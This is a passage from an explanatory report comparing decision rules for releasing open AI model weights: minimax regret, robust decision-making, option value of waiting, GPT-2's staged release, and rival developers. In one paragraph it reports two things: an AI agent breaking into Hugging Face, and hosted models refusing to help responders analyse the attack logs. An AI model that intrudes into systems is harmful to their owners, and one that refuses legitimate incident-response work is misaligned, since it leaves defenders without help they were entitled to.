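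The minimax regret choice also depends on which scenarios the analysts include. Suppose a developer has to set a single quantity, such as the number of months to wait before publication. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly standard mathematical conditions, at most two scenarios determine the choice, however many are included. They conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

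### Expected regret over a range of probabilities

If a developer can narrow *q* to a range, it can find each option's highest expected regret within that range and choose the option for which this figure is lowest. In the worked example, the expected regrets are 400*q* for release, 30 + 50*q* for staged release and 100(1 − *q*) for withholding.

| Accepted range of *q* | Release | Staged release | Withhold | Choice |
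|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 20 | 32.5 | 99.9 | Release |
| 1% to 20% | 80 | 40 | 99 | Staged release |
| 1% to 50% | 200 | 55 | 99 | Staged release |
| 40% to 90% | 360 | 75 | 60 | Withhold |

As Halpern and Leung explain, this rule gives the same choice as expected value when the range is a single number, and the same choice as ordinary minimax regret when the range is 0% to 100%. Maxmin expected utility recommended withholding for the range of 1% to 50% because its choice depended only on the top of the range. The regret rule's choice also depends on the bottom. If the last range in the table started at 1% instead of 40%, withholding's highest expected regret would rise to 99 and the developer would choose staged release.

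In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider a clinician who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, and who knows only a range for the probability of illness. They measure regret against a different benchmark, the choice of someone who knew that probability but not whether the patient was ill. To minimize the largest regret, the clinician should act as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range.

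The two versions can disagree. Suppose a developer can only release or withhold, so that release has the higher expected value when *q* is below 20%. If *q* lies between 1% and 30%, the clinician's version favours release because the midpoint, 15.5%, is below that threshold. The version in the table favours withholding because it compares the developer with someone who knows which world is real. By that comparison, the largest regret is 99 for withholding and 120 for release. The clinician's version makes most sense when there is a true frequency to know, such as the share of similar patients who are ill. It is much less clear what the true *q* would be for a single model release.

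Halpern and Leung apply their weights to expected regret, so a probability that fits the evidence badly counts for less. Suppose *q* is 1% under one theory and 50% under another. With equal weights, the developer chooses staged release. If the second theory fits the evidence only a tenth as well as the first, the highest weighted regrets are 20 for release and 30.5 for staged release, so the developer chooses release.

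Dominitz and Manski give each world a weight from 0 to 1, its "degree of membership" in the set of possible worlds. The weights need not add up to one. If the mild world has a weight of 1, the developer releases at once when the severe world's weight is below 0.075, and otherwise chooses staged release. A far-fetched world no longer has as much influence as a likely one, but the developer has to justify the weights it chooses. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether decision-makers find such weights useful.

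## Which release policy does tolerably well across many futures?

Expected value, maximin and minimax regret each pick one option from a fixed list. With robust decision-making, a developer instead tests every option in many possible futures, looks for the futures where each one does badly, and uses the results to design a better option. The option the developer settles on may be the best one in only a few of those futures.

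### From predictions to stress tests

The method began in the early 1990s at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Lempert and Popper recall that they were studying climate change and Eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could help prepare for future wars.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) defined deep uncertainty in a broad sense that suits open weights. They argued that a policy designed around a best guess may fail when something surprising happens, so analysts should spend less effort predicting the long-term future and more finding actions that make sense today.

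Decision analysts usually try to agree on the probabilities before ranking the options. Robust decision-making starts with the options instead. Two people who put *q* at 1% and 20% might agree on an option that does tolerably well at both values, even if they never agree on *q*.

An analysis needs a list of options, the uncertainties that the chooser can't control, measures of success, and the relationships among them. For a release decision, the uncertainties might be *q* and the size of the losses, and the measure might be expected value. A computer calculates how each option would do in hundreds to millions of futures. Analysts then look for what the bad results have in common, change the options, and run the calculations again.

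Lempert and colleagues looked for strategies for sustainable development in the twenty-first century that would be robust, meaning they would do tolerably well across many futures. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust. They then tried strategies with milestones, followed by a contingent strategy they called Safety Valve, and searched for the futures where Safety Valve did worst. They found that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives. Staged release is adaptive because the developer decides whether to take the next step based on what it learned from the last one.

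### Five tests of the worked example

A very small version of the method can use five values of *q* as its futures. An option passes in a given future if its expected regret there is no more than 30, measured against the best choice open to someone who knows *q* but not which world is real.

| *q* | Release | Staged release | Withhold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0 | 29.65 | 99.5 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 95 |
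| 5% | 0 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Tests passed | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Staged release passes all five tests, although it is the best option in only one of them. Release fails when *q* is above about 17%, withholding fails when *q* is below about 27%, and staged release fails only when *q* is above about 67%.

The tolerance of 30 is a value judgment about how much expected benefit the developer will give up, for itself and everyone else, to avoid depending on one estimate of *q*. With a tolerance of 10, release would still pass three tests but staged release would pass only two. With a tolerance of 100, staged release and withholding would both pass all five, while release would still fail at 50%.

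In some industries, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability but don't directly state an acceptable level of risk.

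The results also depend on the benchmark. Measured against someone who knows which world is real, the expected regret of staged release is 30 + 50*q*. This exceeds 30 for every positive *q*, so staged release would fail all five tests, while release would still pass three.

The choice of tests also affects how many each option passes. Three of the five values are 5% or lower, which favours release. A more pessimistic developer might test 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Withholding would then pass four tests, staged release three and release one. Counting passes gives every test the same weight, much like treating all worlds as equally likely. The ranges of *q* over which each option passes are more useful than the counts, because they don't depend on which values the developer tests.

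### Repairing a weak point

A fuller analysis would vary the payoffs too. Suppose someone else involved in the decision thinks immediate release would lose 4,000 in the severe world and staged release would lose 800, either because they expect a worse attack or because they give the same attack more weight. Repeating the five tests with these losses brings the total to ten. Staged release passes eight, immediate release passes five and withholding passes four.

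Staged release fails the two tests that combine the larger losses with a *q* of 20% or 50%. With those losses, it fails whenever *q* is above about 11.5%. The developer could improve the plan by making its steps better at detecting the danger, which they now miss one time in five. If the steps missed it only about 3% of the time, with no extra delay, staged release would pass all ten tests.

But stricter steps would probably cause some delay, and staged release passes the test at 0.1% by only 0.35. The plan would fail that test if the stricter steps caused a loss of more than about 0.4 in the mild world. The developer could make the extra checks conditional, adding a round of outside testing only when an early step turns up a warning sign. In the mild world, the loss would then occur only after a false alarm. If even that loss is too large, the developer has to decide whether failing at a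 very low *q* matters less than failing at a high one with larger losses.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) examines how much pollution to add to a lake. Too much would push the lake past an unknown threshold into eutrophication, where excess nutrients upset the ecosystem, perhaps permanently. Lempert and Collins used a simple computer model to compare maximizing expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robust decision-making.

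One of the three robust approaches gives up some performance under the best estimate to be less sensitive to assumptions. Another favors a strategy that is good enough over a wide range of futures, as the five tests do, and the third keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. They also thought the robust approaches captured the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings.

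Other research on the lake suggests that optimizing for the wrong assumptions is dangerous. *The Lake Problem*, an overview of this literature, describes a 2003 study in which people who maximized expected utility could make the lake collapse periodically because they were unsure of the threshold. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse when the researchers tested it under deep uncertainty.

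The lake is more like a series of open releases than a single one. Each release adds to what people can download, and nobody knows how much capability would make serious misuse common. But some lakes recover when people pollute them less, while the capability a developer has already published stays available even if it holds back its next model.

The condition about a rich set of options matters for open weights. If the developer in the worked example could only release or withhold, neither option would pass all five tests, because release would fail at 50% and withholding would fail at 5% and below. Staged release makes a robust choice possible, so people who debate release as a yes-or-no question leave out the option this method would favour.

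The three versions can also lead to different choices about open weights. If *q* is 5%, moving from immediate to staged release reduces the expected value from 75 to 62.5 but improves the worst payoff from −400 to −80. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as a similar trade, accepting slightly worse expected performance for much better performance in the worst cases. A developer that cared only about keeping its options open would withhold the weights.

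### Whom does withholding delay?

The worked example has only two worlds and treats all attackers alike. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a larger model of the decision, where the effect of withholding depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can find a substitute. It compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and offers hosted or otherwise restricted access.
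- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights on a set date.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once with few safeguards.

Unlike staged release, the defender-first window commits the developer to a publication date, whatever it learns in the meantime.

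Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Defenders with few resources often lack these routes. In Commey's central case, these attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, and these defenders need about 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers act mainly when access is easy.

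Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it has one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release raises this chance to 1, adding e^(−λ*t*). In the central case, release raises the chance of access at one year by 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders' expected capability.

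This does not settle whether release is better. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so release gives them almost the full capability. The model may also be more useful for attack than defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

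A defender-first window gives an exclusive head start only if defenders put protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts for τ years, the chance of this is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)],

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With the central values, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time. Making the window longer would hardly help, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine.

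Commey ranks the policies by adding up their benefits over time, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Harm grows faster than the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities. The best policy in the central case is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The inputs are illustrative, and Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since the model capped windows at two years.

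### How the bounds change the winner

Commey then varied thirteen inputs, including the rates at which people find substitutes, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the benefits of openness and the severity of irreversible losses. Commey tested three sets of 2,048 combinations, with narrow, medium and wide limits on the inputs. In every set, each policy was best in at least one combination. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which each policy was best.

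| Best policy | Narrow limits | Medium limits | Wide limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlled access | 7.7 | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8 | 74.9 | 57.1 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

With medium limits, safeguarded open weights won 43.6% of the time and the defender-first window won 31.3%. Safeguarded open weights had the largest share of wins in all three sets, but with wide limits they led controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%. The wide set includes combinations in which open weights have no extra benefits, so someone who considers those combinations absurd would reject much of the support for controlled access. Someone who thinks the narrow limits leave out serious misuse would likewise reject much of the support for release.

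In the medium set, opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness affected the result most. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations where opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness rose. The speed at which sophisticated attackers found substitutes, relative to defenders, made less difference: controlled access won 25.3% of the time in the quarter where they were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest. A developer that argues for release only on the grounds that foreign governments will get the capability anyway therefore leaves out two more influential inputs.

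Commey says that the shares are not probabilities. If safeguarded release wins 43.6% of the combinations, that does not mean it has a 43.6% chance of being the best policy, because the analyst chose the limits of each range and the inputs may be much more likely to fall in one part of a range than another.

A policy can also be the best option often without being robust. In the worked example's five tests, release is best three times and staged release only once, but only staged release stays within the tolerance every time. In Commey's central case, safeguarded open weights fall short of the defender-first window by 0.045, while minimally restricted weights fall short by 0.888. A count of winners would not show this difference. To support a claim of robustness, an analyst would have to report how far each policy falls short across all the combinations and how large a shortfall is acceptable.

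Some of the wins are also too narrow to mean much. With medium limits, the median lead was 0.227, but the best policy led by less than 0.01 in 6.9% of combinations. Most of these near ties involved the defender-first window, which won 118 of its 642 combinations by less than 0.01.

Analysts can reduce the influence of extreme cases without assigning exact probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest starting with core scenarios and requiring that any extreme version be less likely than its core scenario. In the worked example, if *q* is 20% and the larger losses of 4,000 and 800 are at most as likely as the original ones, the largest expected regret of staged release falls from 104 to 32, which is still slightly above a tolerance of 30. People would still have to agree on which scenario is the core one.

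### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI risk estimates have no sound basis, so they want governments to choose robust policies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a policy robust if it stays helpful, or at least does no harm, when its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They also want policies that people with different values can accept, and they are wary of restrictions on freedom that rest on beliefs others can reasonably reject.

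Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could set up early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and help software developers use AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. They use the phrase loosely, since the measures cost money and would involve some regret in the technical sense if they proved unnecessary.

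Narayanan and Kapoor think that open releases promote competition and give more defenders access to AI, which would help if AI develops as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. But they accept that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Open release is therefore not fully robust by their own definition, since it could do harm if their main assumption is wrong. Changing course would also affect only future releases.

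There are several reasons not to rely on secrecy. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and falling training costs make restrictions harder to enforce. If only a few companies have the models, many products will depend on the same ones and share their weaknesses, just as Microsoft Windows computers shared the flaws that let worms spread in the 2000s. A society that has relied on keeping weights secret may also be badly prepared if someone steals them. A developer doesn't have to publish its weights for these reasons, but it should test a policy of withholding them against a future in which they leak.

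An incident in July 2026 supports part of the argument about defence by showing that defenders can benefit from a model they control. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's response team asked hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records private. Commey points out two alternatives to publishing weights. A provider could offer an emergency mode to identified responders, or an organisation could keep a vetted, unpublished model on its own machines.

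Better defences can also change which release policies are robust. If they cut losses in the severe world to a quarter, immediate release would lose 100 and staged release 20. Immediate release would then pass all five tests, as staged release does. But the defences have to be in place before the release. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that AI tools for finding security holes tended to favour defenders, and their case against restricting such tools depended on that balance. GLM-5.3 can turn newly published security fixes into attacks, which is a reason to check whether the tools still favour defenders.

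### An untried method for AI releases

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed robust decision-making among several techniques that developers could use to choose between deploying a model, delaying it, restricting it and adding safeguards. The others included cost-benefit analysis, decision trees, and methods that score options on several criteria. They found that the suitability of all these techniques for the most advanced AI systems was "largely untested" and depended heavily on the context. They think cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit when safety is critical and uncertainty is high, but they don't conclude that robust decision-making would do better.

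Analysts have used the method widely for climate and disaster planning, and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents it as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. A flood planner can at least base a simulation on measured rainfall and river levels, but for open weights, nobody has measured several of the most important inputs. Commey's list includes how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would act only if the weights were public.

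## How do irreversibility and rival developers change the choice?

Because withholding is reversible, a developer can hold back its weights now and decide again later. The payoff table has no row for this option, and the omission matters whenever the developer could learn something in the meantime.

In the worked example, immediate release is worth 75 if *q* is 5%. If the developer instead waits until it knows which world is real and publishes only in the mild one, it has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of gaining nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 95 before subtracting any loss from delay. If delay destroys a share *f* of the benefit, waiting is worth 95(1 − *f*), which is more than 75 if *f* is below about 21%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *q*.

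| *q* | Best choice without learning | Its value | Value of waiting before the cost of delay | Largest share of the benefit worth losing to delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | Release | 95 | 99 | 4% |
| 5% | Release | 75 | 95 | 21% |
| 20% | Staged release | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 50% | Withhold | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If a model would be useful for a year and its benefits were spread evenly over that year, a developer with a *q* of 5% could justify waiting up to about two and a half months, and one with a *q* of 1% could justify waiting up to about two weeks.

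### The option value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 introduced this way of thinking. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied decisions to develop land that nobody could later restore. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners choose the irreversible option too often when they replace uncertain future benefits with their averages, because doing so ignores what they might learn later.

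The option value of waiting is the gain from delaying an irreversible step until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two averages. In the notation used here, it is

E[max over *c* of *w*(*c*, *s*)] − max over *c* of E[*w*(*c*, *s*)],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term assumes that the developer learns the state before choosing, and the second that it chooses first. With *q* at 5%, the difference is 95 − 75 = 20. It can't be negative, because someone who learns which world is real can still do whatever they would have done without knowing. Nor does it depend on any dislike of risk.

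*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes this value as a shadow tax on acting now. A developer that ignored the chance to learn could correct its mistake by subtracting 20 from the value of immediate release. Acting now can still be the better choice, as Arrow and Fisher stressed, because irreversibility only reduces the benefits that the chooser weighs against the costs. In the worked example, staged release gives up 30% of the benefit in the mild world. With *q* at 5%, it would be worth only 66.5 even if its steps always caught the danger, so the developer would still do better to publish at once.

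The argument is simplest for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a set of weights is close to one. It can fail when people choose how much to invest, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

Waiting has value only if the developer could learn something that changes the choice. If a test would move *q* from 5% to either 3% or 7%, it has no value, because immediate release would be best after both results. If the test instead detects the severe world half the time and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 85 instead of 95 with *q* at 5%. Waiting is then better than releasing immediately only if delay destroys less than about 10.5% of the benefit.

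A government that waits for evidence may also depend on developers to provide it. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a firm that controls how often it publishes performance and safety results, and predicts that the firm will publish fewer just before a major release.

If the developer is sure to learn the truth, waiting is attractive under the cautious rules too. Let *k* be the loss from delay in the mild world. Waiting scores 100 − *k* in the mild world and 0 in the severe one, so it weakly dominates withholding permanently if *k* is below 100. The two options have the same worst payoff, so a developer using maximin can accept either. Under minimax regret, waiting also beats staged release if *k* is below 80. A developer that plans never to publish therefore needs a reason to think it won't learn enough or learning will take too long.

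Governments may find it harder than developers to keep their options open. A developer can end a delay with one decision, but a law against publication may outlast the reason for it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later called policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give back power once they have it (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on the expertise, information and legal powers they might need later. They warn that building this capacity takes years, so a government that only waits may be unable to act on what it has learned.

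### Learning from tests and learning from use

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible project. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of forest plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether a field is worth developing. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger, and how much to develop depends on how quickly a small amount reveals the answer.

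Two economic models of AI lead to different advice largely because their assumptions about this differ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology grows faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers its estimate of the risk. Switching more sectors does not speed up this learning. In this model, society should start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others as it grows more confident.

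In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it grows at 3.8%, the best plan takes almost 60. Faster growth makes slower adoption better here because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. When the possible damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption. These timescales don't apply to a developer deciding how long to hold back a model that others may overtake within months, but the argument for starting where mistakes do the least harm still applies.

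Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. The model has two periods, and the more people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. The payoffs for release in the worked example can illustrate the result. Suppose that full use gains 100 per period in the mild world and loses 400 in the severe one, that both periods count equally, and that the developer can withdraw the model after the first. Full use in the first period reveals which world is real, so the expected total is

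(100 − 500*q*) + 100(1 − *q*) = 200 − 600*q*.

This is positive when *q* is below about 33%. Without learning, the developer would go ahead only if *q* were below 20%. With *q* at 30%, it should accept an expected loss of 50 in the first period for an expected gain of 70 in the second.

The table gives Gans's general results relative to what a planner would do if learning were impossible. An optimist is someone who would go ahead without further information.

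| Source of information | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the public | Faster adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Tests and the passage of time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Hosted access is reversible and publishing weights is not, so the strongest argument for speed in Gans's model supports offering hosted access widely and learning from it before deciding whether to publish. But hosted use is an imperfect guide to how people would misuse open weights, because criminals who expect the developer to monitor them may stay away until they can run the model themselves.

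### When only release would reveal the harm

Some facts about open weights may come to light only after publication, such as how many people would attempt an attack once they had an unmonitored copy. Gans's model shows why a developer can't simply publish in order to find out. Let *x* be the level of use in the first period, from 0 for none to 1 for full use, and suppose that nobody can reduce it afterwards. If the developer would expand to full use after an uneventful first period, the expected total with the same payoffs is

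(1 + *x*)(100 − 500*q*) + 400*q* × *x*(1 − *x*).

The second term is the gain from learning. It is zero when *x* is 0, because nobody learns anything, and when *x* is 1, because there is nothing left to hold back. The best starting level is about 71% of full use for an optimist with *q* at 15%, and about 44% for a pessimist with *q* at 22%. If they expected to learn nothing, the optimist would start at 100% and the pessimist would not start at all.

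A developer has almost no way to publish weights partially, because it cannot release them to only 44% of the world's attackers. If only full publication would reveal the harm, the developer would learn of it too late to help with that model. Waiting would give it no evidence of its own, so it has to decide using its present estimate of *q*. It can still learn from other people's releases, and what it learns from its own may help with the next model.

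A developer can take a middle course by publishing a weaker model first. Suppose the weaker model has a tenth of the stakes, gaining 10 in the mild world and losing 40 in the severe one, and that its release reveals which world is real. With *q* at 25%, publishing the full model at once has an expected value of −25. Publishing the weaker one first loses 2.5 on average but gives a 75% chance of gaining 100 later, for a total expected value of 72.5 before subtracting any loss from delay. This works only if people's use of the weaker model is a good guide to how they would use the stronger one. If the danger appears only above some level of ability, a harmless first release could wrongly suggest that the stronger model is safe.

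### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried a plan of this kind in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company worried that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---:|---:|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
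| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI at first decided not to publish the full model and adopted staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Synced (2019) reported the final step on 5 November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew. Each step was irreversible but committed the company only to a smaller model.

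Four outside research groups studied the full model before its release. People surveyed by Cornell University rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the version before that. OpenAI said the small increase from the half-size version to the full model made it more inclined to publish. OpenAI was judging marginal risk only against its own previous release, so it could miss cumulative risk.

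Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which was not accurate enough for people to rely on it alone. All of this came from testing. The public releases mainly added OpenAI's observation, after nine months, that it had "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had done so. The company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, so the lack of observed misuse was only weak evidence that the model was safe.

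It is also unclear what would have stopped the staged release. In August, OpenAI said that its plan could change because of a partner's findings or because someone used the half-size model maliciously. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI continued, partly to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted staged release for its own model, Grover, approved of the intention but questioned the publicity. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the delay achieved little because other people could easily reproduce the work, though it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to reproduce the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication,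 because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from similar models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the episode a useful experiment that had shown how many details a developer has to get right.

OpenAI chose its own research partners, and outside testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral third party should decide who gets a model early. The developer also has to keep control of the weights between the steps of a staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access before publishing it in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

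### The unilateralist's curse

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some developers of similar systems, including Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, had followed its example and held back their largest models. Later that month, two researchers from Brown University published the weights of a full-size replica. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce. Once one group had published, the others could no longer keep a model of that size from the public by withholding their own.

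The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Suppose five developers have equivalent models whose release would be harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To reduce the chance for five developers to 10%, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 2%.

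The curse can arise even when no one is reckless or selfish, since every developer in the example is right 90% of the time. But their errors must be at least partly independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%.

A developer can treat other developers' restraint as evidence that release is harmful. Suppose that *q* is 5% before anyone examines the model, and that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe release harmful. A developer that judges release safe should lower *q* to about 0.6%. If it then learns that one other developer disagrees, the two judgments cancel out and *q* returns to 5%. If all four others disagree, *q* rises to about 97%, so the developer should trust their judgment over its own. In practice, their restraint is weaker evidence than this, because companies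 also withhold weights to protect their income.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence before acting, or defer to what the group would decide. If the five developers published only when a majority judged the release safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to just under 1%. Each developer would have to accept the vote even when it was sure the others were wrong, and a sixth developer that refused to take part could still publish.

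### Small risks over many releases

The same arithmetic applies to one developer that releases weights repeatedly. If each release carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% over twenty releases and 39% over fifty. To keep the total risk over twenty releases below 5%, the developer would have to keep the risk of each below about 0.26%. A limit on the risk of each release therefore limits the total risk only if someone also limits the number of releases, counting those of every developer.

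The 18% depends on the risks being independent. If they are, the developer learns nothing about the twentieth release from nineteen harmless ones. Suppose instead that the 1% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether any terrorist group wants to use such models, so that either all twenty releases would cause a catastrophe or none would. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then still 1%, and after one harmless release the developer knows the rest would be harmless too. Real releases fall between these cases. Each model is also usually more capable than the last, which makes a record of harmless releases less reassuring.

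### When a rival is about to publish

A developer often believes that if it holds back, a rival will soon publish an equivalent model. Let *p* be the chance that a rival does so regardless of the developer's decision and before the developer could learn which world is real. If the rival publishes, the benefits and harm of openness occur anyway, so the developer's choice matters only with probability 1 − *p*. With *q* at 5% and *p* at 80%, immediate release adds 15 instead of 75 and waiting adds 19 instead of 95, so the gain from waiting shrinks from 20 to 4. In the severe world, withholding prevents an expected loss of 80 instead of 400.

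The rival reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so the best option stays the same. If *q* is 40%, immediate release does harm on average whether *p* is zero or 80%. If someone else will publish anyway, the decision matters less, but this alone is not a reason to publish. It becomes one only when combined with a further claim, such as that attackers will get the rival's model while defenders will not, a case that Commey models.

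A fixed loss from delay can change the decision, though. If waiting loses the developer 5 in customers whatever the rival does, waiting is still worthwhile when it would otherwise gain 20, but not when it would gain 4. Competition also widens the gap between what is good for the developer and what is good for everyone else. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A developer that received the whole benefit of release but bore only a tenth of the loss would prefer release to withholding for any *q* up to about 71%, instead of 20%.

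More often, a rival will eventually publish, and the developer is unsure only about when. Recent open models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so a leading developer that withholds its weights may keep an ability out of public reach for a few months. The delay helps only if defenders use it. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a similar problem in the development of advanced AI, where a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control without letting a rival catch up. In Gan's scenario, the regulator has 30 months, and safety research needs at least 17.2 of them to reduce the danger enough, even with all the laboratory's computing power. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both goals. The inputs are one group's judgments, not measurements. For open weights, the comparable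 test is whether defenders can finish their repairs before the rival publishes.

A developer can also get the missing evidence by letting a rival release first and seeing whether misuse follows, without having caused it. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's AI policies in the same way, which tempts each of them to leave the experiment to others. For open weights, the evidence may come too late, because the rival's weights will already be public.

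The developer's own behaviour may also influence *p*. If five developers each publish because they expect one of the others to do so, all five forecasts come true, even if none would have published alone. Restraint can also spread, as it did for some months among the developers who followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Suppose withholding the weights lowers the chance of a rival's release from 80% to 60%. It then prevents an expected loss of 160 instead of 80 in the severe world, but gives up an expected benefit of 40 instead of 20 in the mild world.

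## Which rules do developers and governments follow in practice?

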